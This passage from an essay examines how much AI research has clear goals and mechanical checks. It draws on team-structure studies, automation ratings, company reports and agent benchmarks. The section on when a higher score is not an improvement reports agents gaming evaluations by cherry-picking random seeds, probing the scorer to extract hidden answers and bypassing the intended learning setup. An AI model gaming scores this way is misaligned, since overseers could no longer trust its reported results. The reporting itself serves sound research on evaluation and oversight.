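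Some scientists now spend their whole careers in supporting roles. Walsh and Lee (2015), in *The bureaucratization of science*, used survey data on scientific projects to show that larger groups are more bureaucratic, with more division of labor, standardization, hierarchy and decentralization, though each additional member makes less difference than the last. In a set of slides, *rethinking science as a vocation*, Lee and Walsh warn that this bureaucratization pushes trainees to specialize too early, producing "supporting scientists" who have important skills but may be unable to carry out a complete project of their own. By Anthropic's account, Claude has a similar limitation, since it can find a method but is much weaker at choosing a goal.

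### Does it matter how many people choose the question?

A company could have a handful of people choose the questions and give the rest of the work to agents. The nearest human equivalent is a team in which a few members lead and the others support them. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) examined what such teams produce.

One study used 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* to sort the 25 most common research activities into three groups, based on which activities the same people tended to do. Leading included conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing. Direct support included collecting data, performing experiments and analyzing results, and indirect support included commenting and editing. Interpreting results was therefore grouped with leading, while analyzing them was grouped with direct support.

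A team's L ratio is the number of members with a leading role divided by the total number of members. A team of five with two leaders has an L ratio of 0.4, which was about the average. A neural network was then trained to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without contribution statements. Teams with a higher ratio, called flat teams, were more likely to write papers that combined topics in unusual ways. Flat teams' papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Tall teams, which have few leaders, more often developed existing ideas, and their leaders published more.

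The pattern remained when Xu and colleagues compared papers by the same person on teams of the same size, so it isn't just that inventive people prefer flat or small teams. But they say the direction of causation is unclear. A new kind of project may require more people to discuss what to do, so the novelty could cause the flatness. Their estimated ratios were also imprecise, with a correlation of 0.66 to the true ones, and an unusual combination of topics isn't necessarily valuable.

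If a flat team structure does contribute to novelty, one person directing a thousand agents could be a very tall team, producing a lot of work that mostly extends existing research. That might be enough for fast progress in AI if, as Favaro and Clark argue, most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks. The comparison assumes that the agents only carry out instructions. Agents that proposed their own questions would count as leaders by Xu and colleagues' definition.

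### Unexpected results

Scientists also choose questions after a project has begun, because their results often surprise them. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in leading molecular biology laboratories in the early 1990s and recorded their meetings. More than half of the results that the scientists discussed were unexpected.

When a result surprised them, the scientists usually suspected a mistake in the method first, and they repeated or changed the experiment. If the surprise persisted, they looked for a new explanation, often by comparing the result with what was known about another gene or organism, and designed the next experiments to test that explanation. They did much of this as a group. The person who ran the experiment might be attached to the original hypothesis, and colleagues with no stake in it suggested alternatives.

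In these laboratories, many of the questions for one study came from carrying out the previous one. This makes it harder for people to delegate execution to an agent and still choose the questions themselves. An agent that dismisses an odd result as a bug, or reports only a final score, may discard what would have led to the next question without anybody noticing. Machine learning has the same problem. Hugging Face's team discovered the faulty starting values in SmolLM3 only because someone thought the model's test scores looked too low.

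The laboratories Dunbar studied show how running experiments can be separated from directing the research. Students and junior researchers ran most of the experiments, and the head of the laboratory heard about the results in meetings. A lab head can direct a project this way for years without touching the equipment, as long as someone reports the strange results. An AI agent running the experiments would have to recognize which results are strange. That takes some judgment, but less than deciding what to do about them.

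It might still help to have experienced people close to the experiments. Haeussler and Sauermann identified the members of each team whose earlier papers had above-average citations for that team. Papers received more citations when more of these members had performed experiments. Perhaps these people are better at recognizing an interesting surprise, or they join in when a project already looks promising. The link disappeared when they ranked members by number of earlier papers instead, so it is weak evidence. Walsh, Lee and Tang (2019) argue in *Pathogenic organization in science* that the division of labor may also be a key factor behind failures in science, such as papers that journals have to retract.

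### Changes since ChatGPT

Scientists have had general-purpose language models since late 2022, so one can check whether they have begun to hand off execution while still coming up with the ideas themselves. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) compared contribution statements from 117,211 PLOS ONE papers published between 2018 and 2025. They combined the journal's 14 current roles into six broader ones. One of these, ideation, covers both forming the research question and choosing the methods.

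Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team's members credited with ideation fell by 2.6 percentage points. For a team of ten, that is about one fewer person credited with ideation for every four papers. The share credited with writing fell by 2.7 points, while the share credited with execution, which covers analysis and experiments, fell by only 0.9 points. The share working on data and code had been rising, but in 2025 it was about the same as in 2022.

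This result is unexpected if machines take over execution first and leave the thinking to people. But the figures also do not show that models are coming up with the ideas. Bianchini and Coroama's explanation is that one researcher with a language model needs fewer colleagues per task, because the model can supply some of what they used to contribute. A researcher who now spends half as long on code still gets full credit for it in the statements, so they could stay the same even if the amount of human work changed a lot. Since ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, there is no unaffected group of scientists to compare with.

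Bianchini and Coroama also rated AI's role in their own study on a scale from 0 to 5. They gave it 2 for forming the question, choosing methods and validating results, and 3 for formal analysis and writing. They rated it higher for software and data preparation, and gave it 0 for supervision and raising money. The argument about well-structured problems predicts this order, but the ratings are two people's judgment of a single paper.

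### Why these are not shares of well-structured work

These studies don't directly measure the share of scientific work that is ill-structured. For example, the 40% of authors with leading roles can't be treated as the share that AI would find hard, because a count of authors doesn't measure how much value each one produces. One person's idea may determine whether a paper matters at all, and a brilliant idea is worth little if the experiment fails.

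Data on how scientists spend their hours have the same limitation. The best-known figures for US scientists come from the Faculty Workload Survey of the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of universities and government funding agencies. In both 2005 and 2012, researchers with federal grants estimated that about 42% of their time for those projects went to administrative requirements. Automating all of that might free a lot of time for research, but we still would not know whether the remaining 58% was well structured. The figure also depends on how the government awards grants, and researchers at AI companies have no such grants to report on.

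The work that a scientist can delegate also differs from the work that a machine can check. A student can interview patients or dissect a mouse, but no program can confirm that they did it well. A supervisor can even hand over a vague question, such as why a cell culture keeps dying, and judge the answer by talking to the student. Both kinds of task would count as support, though a program can't check either. Conversely, a program can quickly check whether training code runs faster, but the job of speeding it up may go to one of the most senior engineers because few others can do it.

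Some of the findings probably apply to machine learning. Either explanation for why direction grows more slowly than execution would hold for a team training models as well as for one studying cells, and unexpected results are common in both fields. The percentages are less likely to apply. Only 3% of the papers Bianchini and Coroama studied were in computer science, and the work that AI companies keep secret produces no contribution statements. Laboratory scientists also depend on physical skills and materials, whereas an agent with enough computing time can run a machine-learning experiment entirely in code.

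Senior people's roles also differ. In PLOS journals, scientists who had been publishing for 14 years or more were less likely to have performed the experiments than to have done any other task, but the senior AI researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 still spent much of the day writing and debugging code. Before coding agents arrived, machine learning divided thinking and doing between different people less than biology did, so there is less experience of how well machine learning researchers can direct experiments they don't run themselves.

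## How much of AI research has a clear goal and a quick check?

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much of AI research has a clear goal and a quick check. The closest evidence is a list of the tasks that make up AI research, several sets of ratings of how much of the work AI does, and one company's breakdown of what its agents produce. Much of this evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies release such figures voluntarily, sporadically and using their own measures, which makes the companies hard to compare.

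### A list of what AI researchers do

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. Its nearest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything such a researcher does and is therefore too broad to tell whether it has a clear goal or a quick check.

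Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore wrote a more detailed list for AI research alone, drawing on earlier literature and their own brainstorming. The table shows what each of the list's six phases covers.

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
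| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside the company |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

Each phase is divided into subcategories, which contain the tasks. The "Run" phase, for example, has three: monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the released model stable and fast. Monitoring runs means catching problems while a run is in progress and getting it working normally again.

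The three authors also rated how much current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists, while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

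Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective and the whole list a first attempt, and they invite researchers to point out missing or wrongly described tasks. The way they divided the work also makes it harder to count well-structured tasks. They split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. They also divided tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, more finely than others because people disagree about those tasks most.

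Both choices make sense for a list meant to track automation, but they mean the tasks are not equal units. Splitting the judgment calls into more tasks raises their share of the count, even if nobody spends more time on them. The percentage of listed tasks that have a quick check would therefore depend partly on what interested the list's authors.

### What a high automation rating means

The eight researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, because models struggled with reasoning, novelty and reliability. They expected automation in the near term to concentrate on coding, but disagreed substantially about how soon AI would take over the rest. Their reasoning was roughly to judge tasks by how much of them AI already did, which may not be a good guide to how well structured the tasks are.

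Anthropic has since had its own models rate its work on Epoch AI's scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026, more than 90% of the company's AI research and development was rated "collaborates" or above. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

The speed of that increase is a reason not to treat it as a measure of structure. Researchers at Anthropic were presumably doing much the same kinds of work in August as in February. The main changes were in how much of that work Claude could do and how much people were willing to hand over. Simon might have replied that some of the work had become better structured for Claude, since in his view structure depends on the solver. But then we can't use the rating to predict which tasks will be hard for AI, and the argument about well-structured problems depends on being able to predict that.

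A high rating doesn't require a mechanical check either, just as handing work to a student doesn't. For example, an agent might write nearly all of a memo from a one-line request, which would count as leading. Conversely, proof checkers could verify every step of a difficult proof long before any model could find one, so theorem proving would have had a low automation rating despite an almost perfect check.

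*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an openly released language model for mathematics and search, includes a more detailed self-assessment. The core contributors rated how autonomous AI had been in each part of the project on a five-level scale. At level 2, AI carries out procedures that people specify. At level 4, it works independently toward objectives that people define, and at level 5 it also chooses the objectives. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never went above 3.

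A machine can score a new architecture, so the low rating for design doesn't come from the lack of a mechanical check. It might come from the expense of testing an architecture at full size, or from the difficulty of thinking of a good one. Cheaper computing would help if expense is the main problem, but if the problem is a lack of good ideas, it would help only if agents could find them by trying many. The contributors' ratings don't show which explanation is right, and they cover only one team's work on one model.

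*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that try to automate research, divides a project into ten stages, from forming an idea and reading the literature to reviewing the finished paper and starting the next round. All nine systems it classes as highly autonomous run experiments and analyze the results, but only four cover the initial idea. (Both counts include one system whose developers say it runs in a closed loop but have not released evidence of how the feedback works.) Several of these systems use a benchmark score or another internal metric to decide when to try again, and others use an automated reviewer.

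According to the survey, agents can often produce a piece of research before the field has a reliable way to judge it. So a system that generates hypotheses and papers hasn't necessarily turned those stages into well-structured problems. It may have automated writing hypotheses without making it any easier to tell whether they are good.

### What OpenAI's agents work on

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used Epoch AI's list to classify, by task, the tokens that coding agents had produced for OpenAI's research organization. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the output.

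Planning may be a larger part of AI research than its share of these figures, because they cover only what agents write. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The figures don't include such decisions when researchers make them in meetings.

Decisions also take fewer words than the work needed to carry them out. Suppose an agent writes a 500-token research plan, and other agents then produce 5 million tokens of code and analysis to carry it out. The plan would be 0.01% of the output, although everything else depended on it. Some judgment is probably also counted under other headings. An agent trying to find out why a training run has slowed down has to choose what to test next, and a classifier would reasonably label that as monitoring or technical help.

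The growth in technical help fits the idea that agents first take over work with a quick check. If an experiment won't start, the researcher can tell right away whether a fix works. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance has declined this year and one team has stopped holding them.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed, but only on tasks whose outcome it could determine, so the success rates describe only work that can be checked afterward. The proportion of tasks left out would roughly indicate how much of the work that researchers delegate has no clear result. Even among successful tasks, more than half of those that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

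OpenAI says it has now reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about how long a well-defined task can be, not how much of the company's research consists of such tasks.

### Anthropic's "single-digit fraction"

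The only explicit figure for the human share comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay, which refers to "the single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting", presumably less than 10%. Anthropic argues there that AI would speed up research even if Claude never acquired good taste, because people could spend most of their time on that fraction, leave the rest to Claude, and each steer far more work than before.

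The figure is assumed as a condition, and Anthropic gives no measurement to support it. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether it is a fraction of hours, tasks or something else. Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, quoted in the essay's previous paragraph, may have suggested the scale. Anthropic's staff can see how frontier research is done, so their impression deserves some weight, though less than a measurement would.

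The share of hours spent setting direction also depends on what counts as setting direction. If it means choosing the problems a team will work on for the next few months, less than 10% of the hours seems plausible. Pistillo and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes deciding which experiments to run. They treat approving consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or a model release, as another kind of decision that people still make.

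In the same essay, Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. If all those decisions counted as direction-setting, direction-setting could hardly be a single-digit percentage of the work. The low figure makes sense only if Claude already makes most of the small decisions and people are left with the large ones. Simon made the same distinction about chess. The estimate could be right about choosing research programs but still be a poor guide to how much judgment it takes to carry them out.

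### Sorting twelve tasks

The table below illustrates how much the answer depends on the definition. It sorts twelve tasks that fit Epoch AI's six phases by the same three properties as before. The entries are rough judgments, and "yes" includes "mostly" and "partly".

| Phase | Task | Goal given? | Mechanical check? | Quick and cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what the team works on next | No | No | No |
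| Decide | Divide computing time among teams | No | No | No |
| Decide | Decide whether to scale up a post-training recipe for mathematics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design | Invent a better training method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design | Write the specification for a new internal tool | Yes | No | No |
| Build | Write the code for an experiment that someone has designed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build | Choose the mixture of training data | Yes | Yes | No |
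| Run | Restart a training run that has crashed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run | Keep a released model fast and available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyze | Explain why an experiment gave an unexpected result | Yes | No | No |
| Analyze | Reproduce a published result with its original code and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communicate | Write a memo on the main findings | Yes | No | No |

Ten of the twelve tasks (83%) count as well structured if the only requirement is a goal. Seven (58%) count if a machine must also be able to check success, and four (33%) if that check must also be quick and cheap. People could therefore agree about every row of the table and still disagree about whether AI research is mostly well structured, because they define the term differently.

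There is some reason to prefer the strictest definition. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, singles out software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify and don't need many new ideas. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years or decades. For 90% reliability, it forecasts tasks that would take a person more like hours or days. If the forecast is right, an easy, inexpensive check greatly increases how much work people can hand over to AI. But the table leaves out a fourth property, whether a task needs many new ideas, which matters because inventing a training method would still be hard for an agent that could test each attempt instantly.

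The eight tasks that fail the strictest test do so for different reasons:

- **The trial is too expensive.** This applies to scaling up the recipe, inventing a training method and choosing the data. More computing power, or small trials that predict large ones better, would move these tasks into the well-structured group.
- **No mechanical check exists.** A program can't tell whether a specification describes the right tool, whether an explanation is the true one, or whether a memo stresses what matters. A language model acting as a judge could give a verdict on all three, and the question would then be how often to believe it.
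- **Nobody has supplied the goal.** Choosing the next project and dividing the computing time both require people to decide what they want, and two teams competing for the same GPUs may want different things.

Only two of the twelve tasks are in the last group, and they are the closest to what Anthropic calls direction-setting. Someone who expects judgment to keep limiting progress could cite all eight as evidence, but would have to explain why neither cheaper experiments nor better judges will deal with the other six.

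The percentages also change easily depending on how tasks are judged and divided. If small trials count as a good enough check for training methods and data mixtures, the strictest share rises from 33% to 50%. If coding an experiment is instead split into three tasks with quick checks (the training code, the data pipeline and the scoring code), the share rises from 33% to 43%, or six out of fourteen, although the work is the same.

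A single row can include tasks of both kinds. When monitoring a run, it is easy to tell that it has crashed or that a restart has worked. But monitoring also includes noticing when a run that looks healthy is going wrong, as happened with SmolLM3, whose loss curve looked fine. An automatic alarm would have caught that fault only if somebody had already thought to compare the new model's test scores with the old one's. Once somebody had, the comparison could become a routine check for every later run, so some of the ill-structured work in AI research creates well-structured tasks.

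### Hours, tasks, tokens and value

One could try to avoid the arbitrary division into tasks by weighting each task by the hours people spend on it. Suppose the four tasks with quick, cheap checks take 60 of every 100 hours a team works, and the other eight take 40. The well-structured share would then be 60% by hours, compared with 33% by number of tasks.

If agents take over nine-tenths of the human work on those four tasks, people will spend 6 hours on them instead of 60, and still spend 40 on the rest. The well-structured share of human hours will fall from 60% to 13%, because 6 is 13% of 46. Anyone surveying the team would then find that 87% of its hours went to ill-structured work, although its research was the same. OpenAI expects a shift like this, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' effort.

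This makes the 2024 interviews more useful than their age suggests. When Owen's interviewees described days full of writing and debugging code, agents had not yet taken over much of that work. A record of researchers' hours today would reflect both the nature of the research and how much of it has been automated. But eight people are too few to estimate a percentage, and nobody can now repeat the interviews at a company where researchers use agents all day.

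People also find it hard to report how they divide their time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how they divided their working time among activities but has not yet analyzed the answers. The answers may need cleaning, since impossible allocations were by far the most common sign of bad data. METR flagged a response if even the lowest reading of someone's answers added up to at least 150% of their time.

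Token counts have the opposite bias from human hours, because a task that agents take over disappears from people's timesheets and appears in the agents' output. A company could truthfully report that, on the same projects, its researchers spend most of their time on judgment and its agents use almost none of their tokens on it. Neither figure would measure what proportion of the research required judgment. Token counts also depend on how wordy a model is and how many failed attempts it makes. A bug that takes an agent fifty tries to fix will generate more tokens than one it fixes immediately, even if the two bugs matter equally.

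None of these measures captures how much each kind of work contributes to progress, which is what we most want to know. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work three times faster, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. These are people's impressions, and in an earlier METR experiment such impressions were much too optimistic. But METR expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because people do more of whatever has become quick to do. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand and isn't very important to the project.

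Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. If work is measured by the hours a person would need to do it, that one cleanup counts for more than several research projects and would considerably raise the well-structured share of the company's work. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so the company evidently hadn't thought it worth four years of an engineer's time.

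For some work, there may be no meaningful way to divide the value among its parts. If a project is worthless without both a good question and a working experiment, crediting the question with 10% of the value would be as arbitrary as crediting it with 90%.

A company could measure structure more directly by taking a random sample of its research tasks and recording, before anyone started on them, who had set the goal, whether a program could check the result and how much computing the check would take. It could weight the sample in several ways and publish the results under each weighting. OpenAI has already sorted its agents' work by phase, so it would need to add a few questions to that exercise and include a sample of the work that people still do themselves. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies report the automation level of each type of task and flag any line of research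 in which AI leads every step. Such a flag would be informative even if the average level hardly changed, because it would show that AI was also leading the decisions about what to study in that line of research.

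## How well do AI agents do when the score is fixed?

Researchers have tested agents on tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score, often with a human result for comparison. Agents have improved quickly on these tasks, and on some they now do better than skilled people. But a rising score doesn't always mean better research, and people had to set up every test.

### The propose-and-score loop

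In a fixed-score task, an agent starts with something that works, such as a program that trains a small language model, and a way of scoring it. It then repeats the same steps:

1. Propose a change, such as a different learning rate.
2. Edit the code and run it.
3. Read the score.
4. Keep the change if the score is better, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
5. Use the result to choose the next change.

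An agent doesn't need to know in advance which ideas are good, because it can try each one and keep those that improve the score. Small gains can also compound. If an agent finds 41 changes that each make a program 10% faster, the program ends up about 50 times as fast (1.1^41). An agent that can run hundreds of trials can therefore make a large improvement from small ideas alone.

Companies train language models in a way that suits them to this loop. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes so many attempts that the scoring has to be automatic and inexpensive, which favors mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. The coding tasks give a model practice at the loop, because to do well on them it has to try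 something, run it, read the error message and try again.

The same training gives a model much less practice at abandoning a question that isn't worth answering, because a program can't easily tell whether that was the right decision. Agents should therefore do better on fixed-score tasks than on open-ended ones. But that advantage would come from how companies train models today, and it might disappear if they found ways to score such decisions.

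### Making training faster

Anthropic's speed-up test, in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model, is a nearly pure example of the loop. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

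These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns that they don't translate into faster training of real models. Comparing the models with each other is fairer, since they all started from the same code. The human figure covers a day's work at most, so we don't know how far a person would get in a week.

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple version of the loop. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a short loop in which an agent repeatedly edits a small model's training code, with many trials scored automatically against a fixed objective. Autoresearch has sped up nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small chatbot.

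People have worked on a similar task in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs in as little time as possible. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR also classified the ideas behind the records by where they came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it another 3 times faster, and ideas they invented during the contest made it another 1.6 times faster. So even among people, most of the gain came from applying what others had already discovered. But the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 both later adopted one of the invented ideas, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters.

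Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow, though not noticeably more so than typical human records of the same period. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts preceded these records or how much the people had helped. But one agent found a bug that human contestants had missed for months, in which the program silently ignored a setting.

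The AI company Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, using a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, each with eight GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry reportedly needed 2,600.

| Model | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
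|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

These are best results, not averages, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the promising ones. The runs also varied in length. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day and needed more than another week to reach 82%. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the company compared the models' best runs at equal time, number of experiments or output.

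No run produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found the same winning ideas. The models differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result or after their own bug crashed the run. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results. They also retried ideas they had rejected, because a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tried to tune.

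A task with a fixed score can still include ill-structured work. Prime Intellect had fixed the goal and the score, but the agents had to decide for themselves which experiment to run next and how far to trust a small improvement. Those decisions take some of the judgment that people expect to remain a human strength, and the best models were much better at them than the rest.

### Improving how models learn

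The speedruns reward efficiency. In other tests, agents have to find a better way to teach a model something, which gives them more choice of approach.

The best-known example concerns a safety problem, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

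*gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)*

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. The student would then score 64.6% if it recovered 23% of the gap, and 79.4% if it recovered 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing results on a forum, and recovered 97%. Their work took five days and 800 agent-hours, and cost about $18,000.

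The agents came up with their own hypotheses and experiments, and did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow. But when each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction, the group improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, like the art students who settled early on what to draw. People could prevent this with little effort, so the experiment supports both the view that agents lack variety and the view that this is easy to fix.

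In a later study, Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of misbehavior in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score on public tests. For deception, it closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers.

Those researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of being able to revise after seeing a score as much as any difference in the quality of ideas. Claude mostly refined techniques that researchers had already published, and 98% of its proposals on sycophancy used the same one.

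Agents have done less well at the broader job of post-training. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark, an agent has ten hours and one GPU to raise a small model's score on a particular test, starting from a model that has only been pretrained. Epoch AI explains that the final result is an average over four such models and seven tests, and that the agent gets no starter code or human help. *ImportAI 449* (2026) notes that the agent may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or substitute another model.

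The best agent in *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9%, while versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* page lists a later score of 37.1% for the model MiniMax M3, which would close about two-fifths of the gap. The agents had only ten hours and one GPU, far less than the developers had, but they could concentrate on one test, while the developers had to make a model that was good at many things. Agents have sometimes beaten the developers under those conditions. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one small model to 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for the developer's own version.

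### Hard problems with a mechanical check

Most of these tasks are modest, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that agents can also do well on hard ones. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude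 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, but its goal was exact and a solution could be checked mechanically. A memo on an experiment might take a competent researcher an hour or two to write, but it can't be checked mechanically. So how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how well structured it is, and to how soon AI will be able to do it.

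The search for a proof was still partly ill structured in Simon's sense, because nobody could list in advance the ideas it might need. A proof checker can confirm individual steps, but it doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to the result, whereas a timer registers every small gain in a program's speed. A clear goal and a trustworthy check were enough even though the method was left open.

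Claude had help with the proof from Levent Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is a far greater intellectual achievement than a better training recipe, but once a computer has checked it, the result holds for good. Most recipes lack this advantage, because one that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

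### When a higher score is not an improvement

The rule "keep the change if the score is better" works only if the score is accurate. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, so the same recipe gives a slightly different result each time. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best of them will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the agent will keep it.

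Agents can also game the score systematically. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some agents trained many copies of a model from different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), picked the copy that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring system. Each test question had two possible answers, so an agent could change a single answer and see whether the score went up. In the coding part of the study, where the student was supposed to learn from the teacher which programs were correct, agents ran the programs to find out.

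None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much, because the agents used them more carefully. Anthropic later used its monitoring model to check about 1,600 transcripts from the study of ten kinds of misbehavior and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%).

Prime Intellect guarded against luck by making agents run a recipe eight times with fixed seeds before claiming a record. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, agents measured the random variation themselves instead of relying on the figure in their instructions, which was slightly too high. These runs tended to rank near the top.

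Even a statistically sound gain achieved without cheating may not carry over to other models or tasks. Wen and colleagues took one of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap on small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were found on. The agents' best method did carry over to mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

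The study of ten kinds of misbehavior had better results. Claude's fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practiced on. Anthropic also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would last through the further training on other tasks that a model at that stage normally gets.

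The gains agents find in small experiments sometimes transfer to larger models and sometimes don't, as with human ideas. METR expects the same of the speedrun, where a method like Muon can be valuable for large models but other tricks help only small ones. A team that uses agents to search for improvements will still need large trials to find out which ones transfer.

### Inventing methods instead of tuning them

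An agent can raise a score by inventing something or by carefully adjusting what is already there, and most of these tests don't distinguish between the two. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate invention in *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent has to improve one component, such as the training objective, and can edit only that part of the code. It can't train for longer, and tasks where it could enlarge the model have a limit on model size.

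For each task, the benchmark gives the agent working code for at least three strong human methods. It then tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each measure, the weakest human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, which penalizes a method that works in only some of them. For example, scores of 80, 80 and 5 give about 32, although their ordinary average is 55.

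| | First attempt | Final submission |
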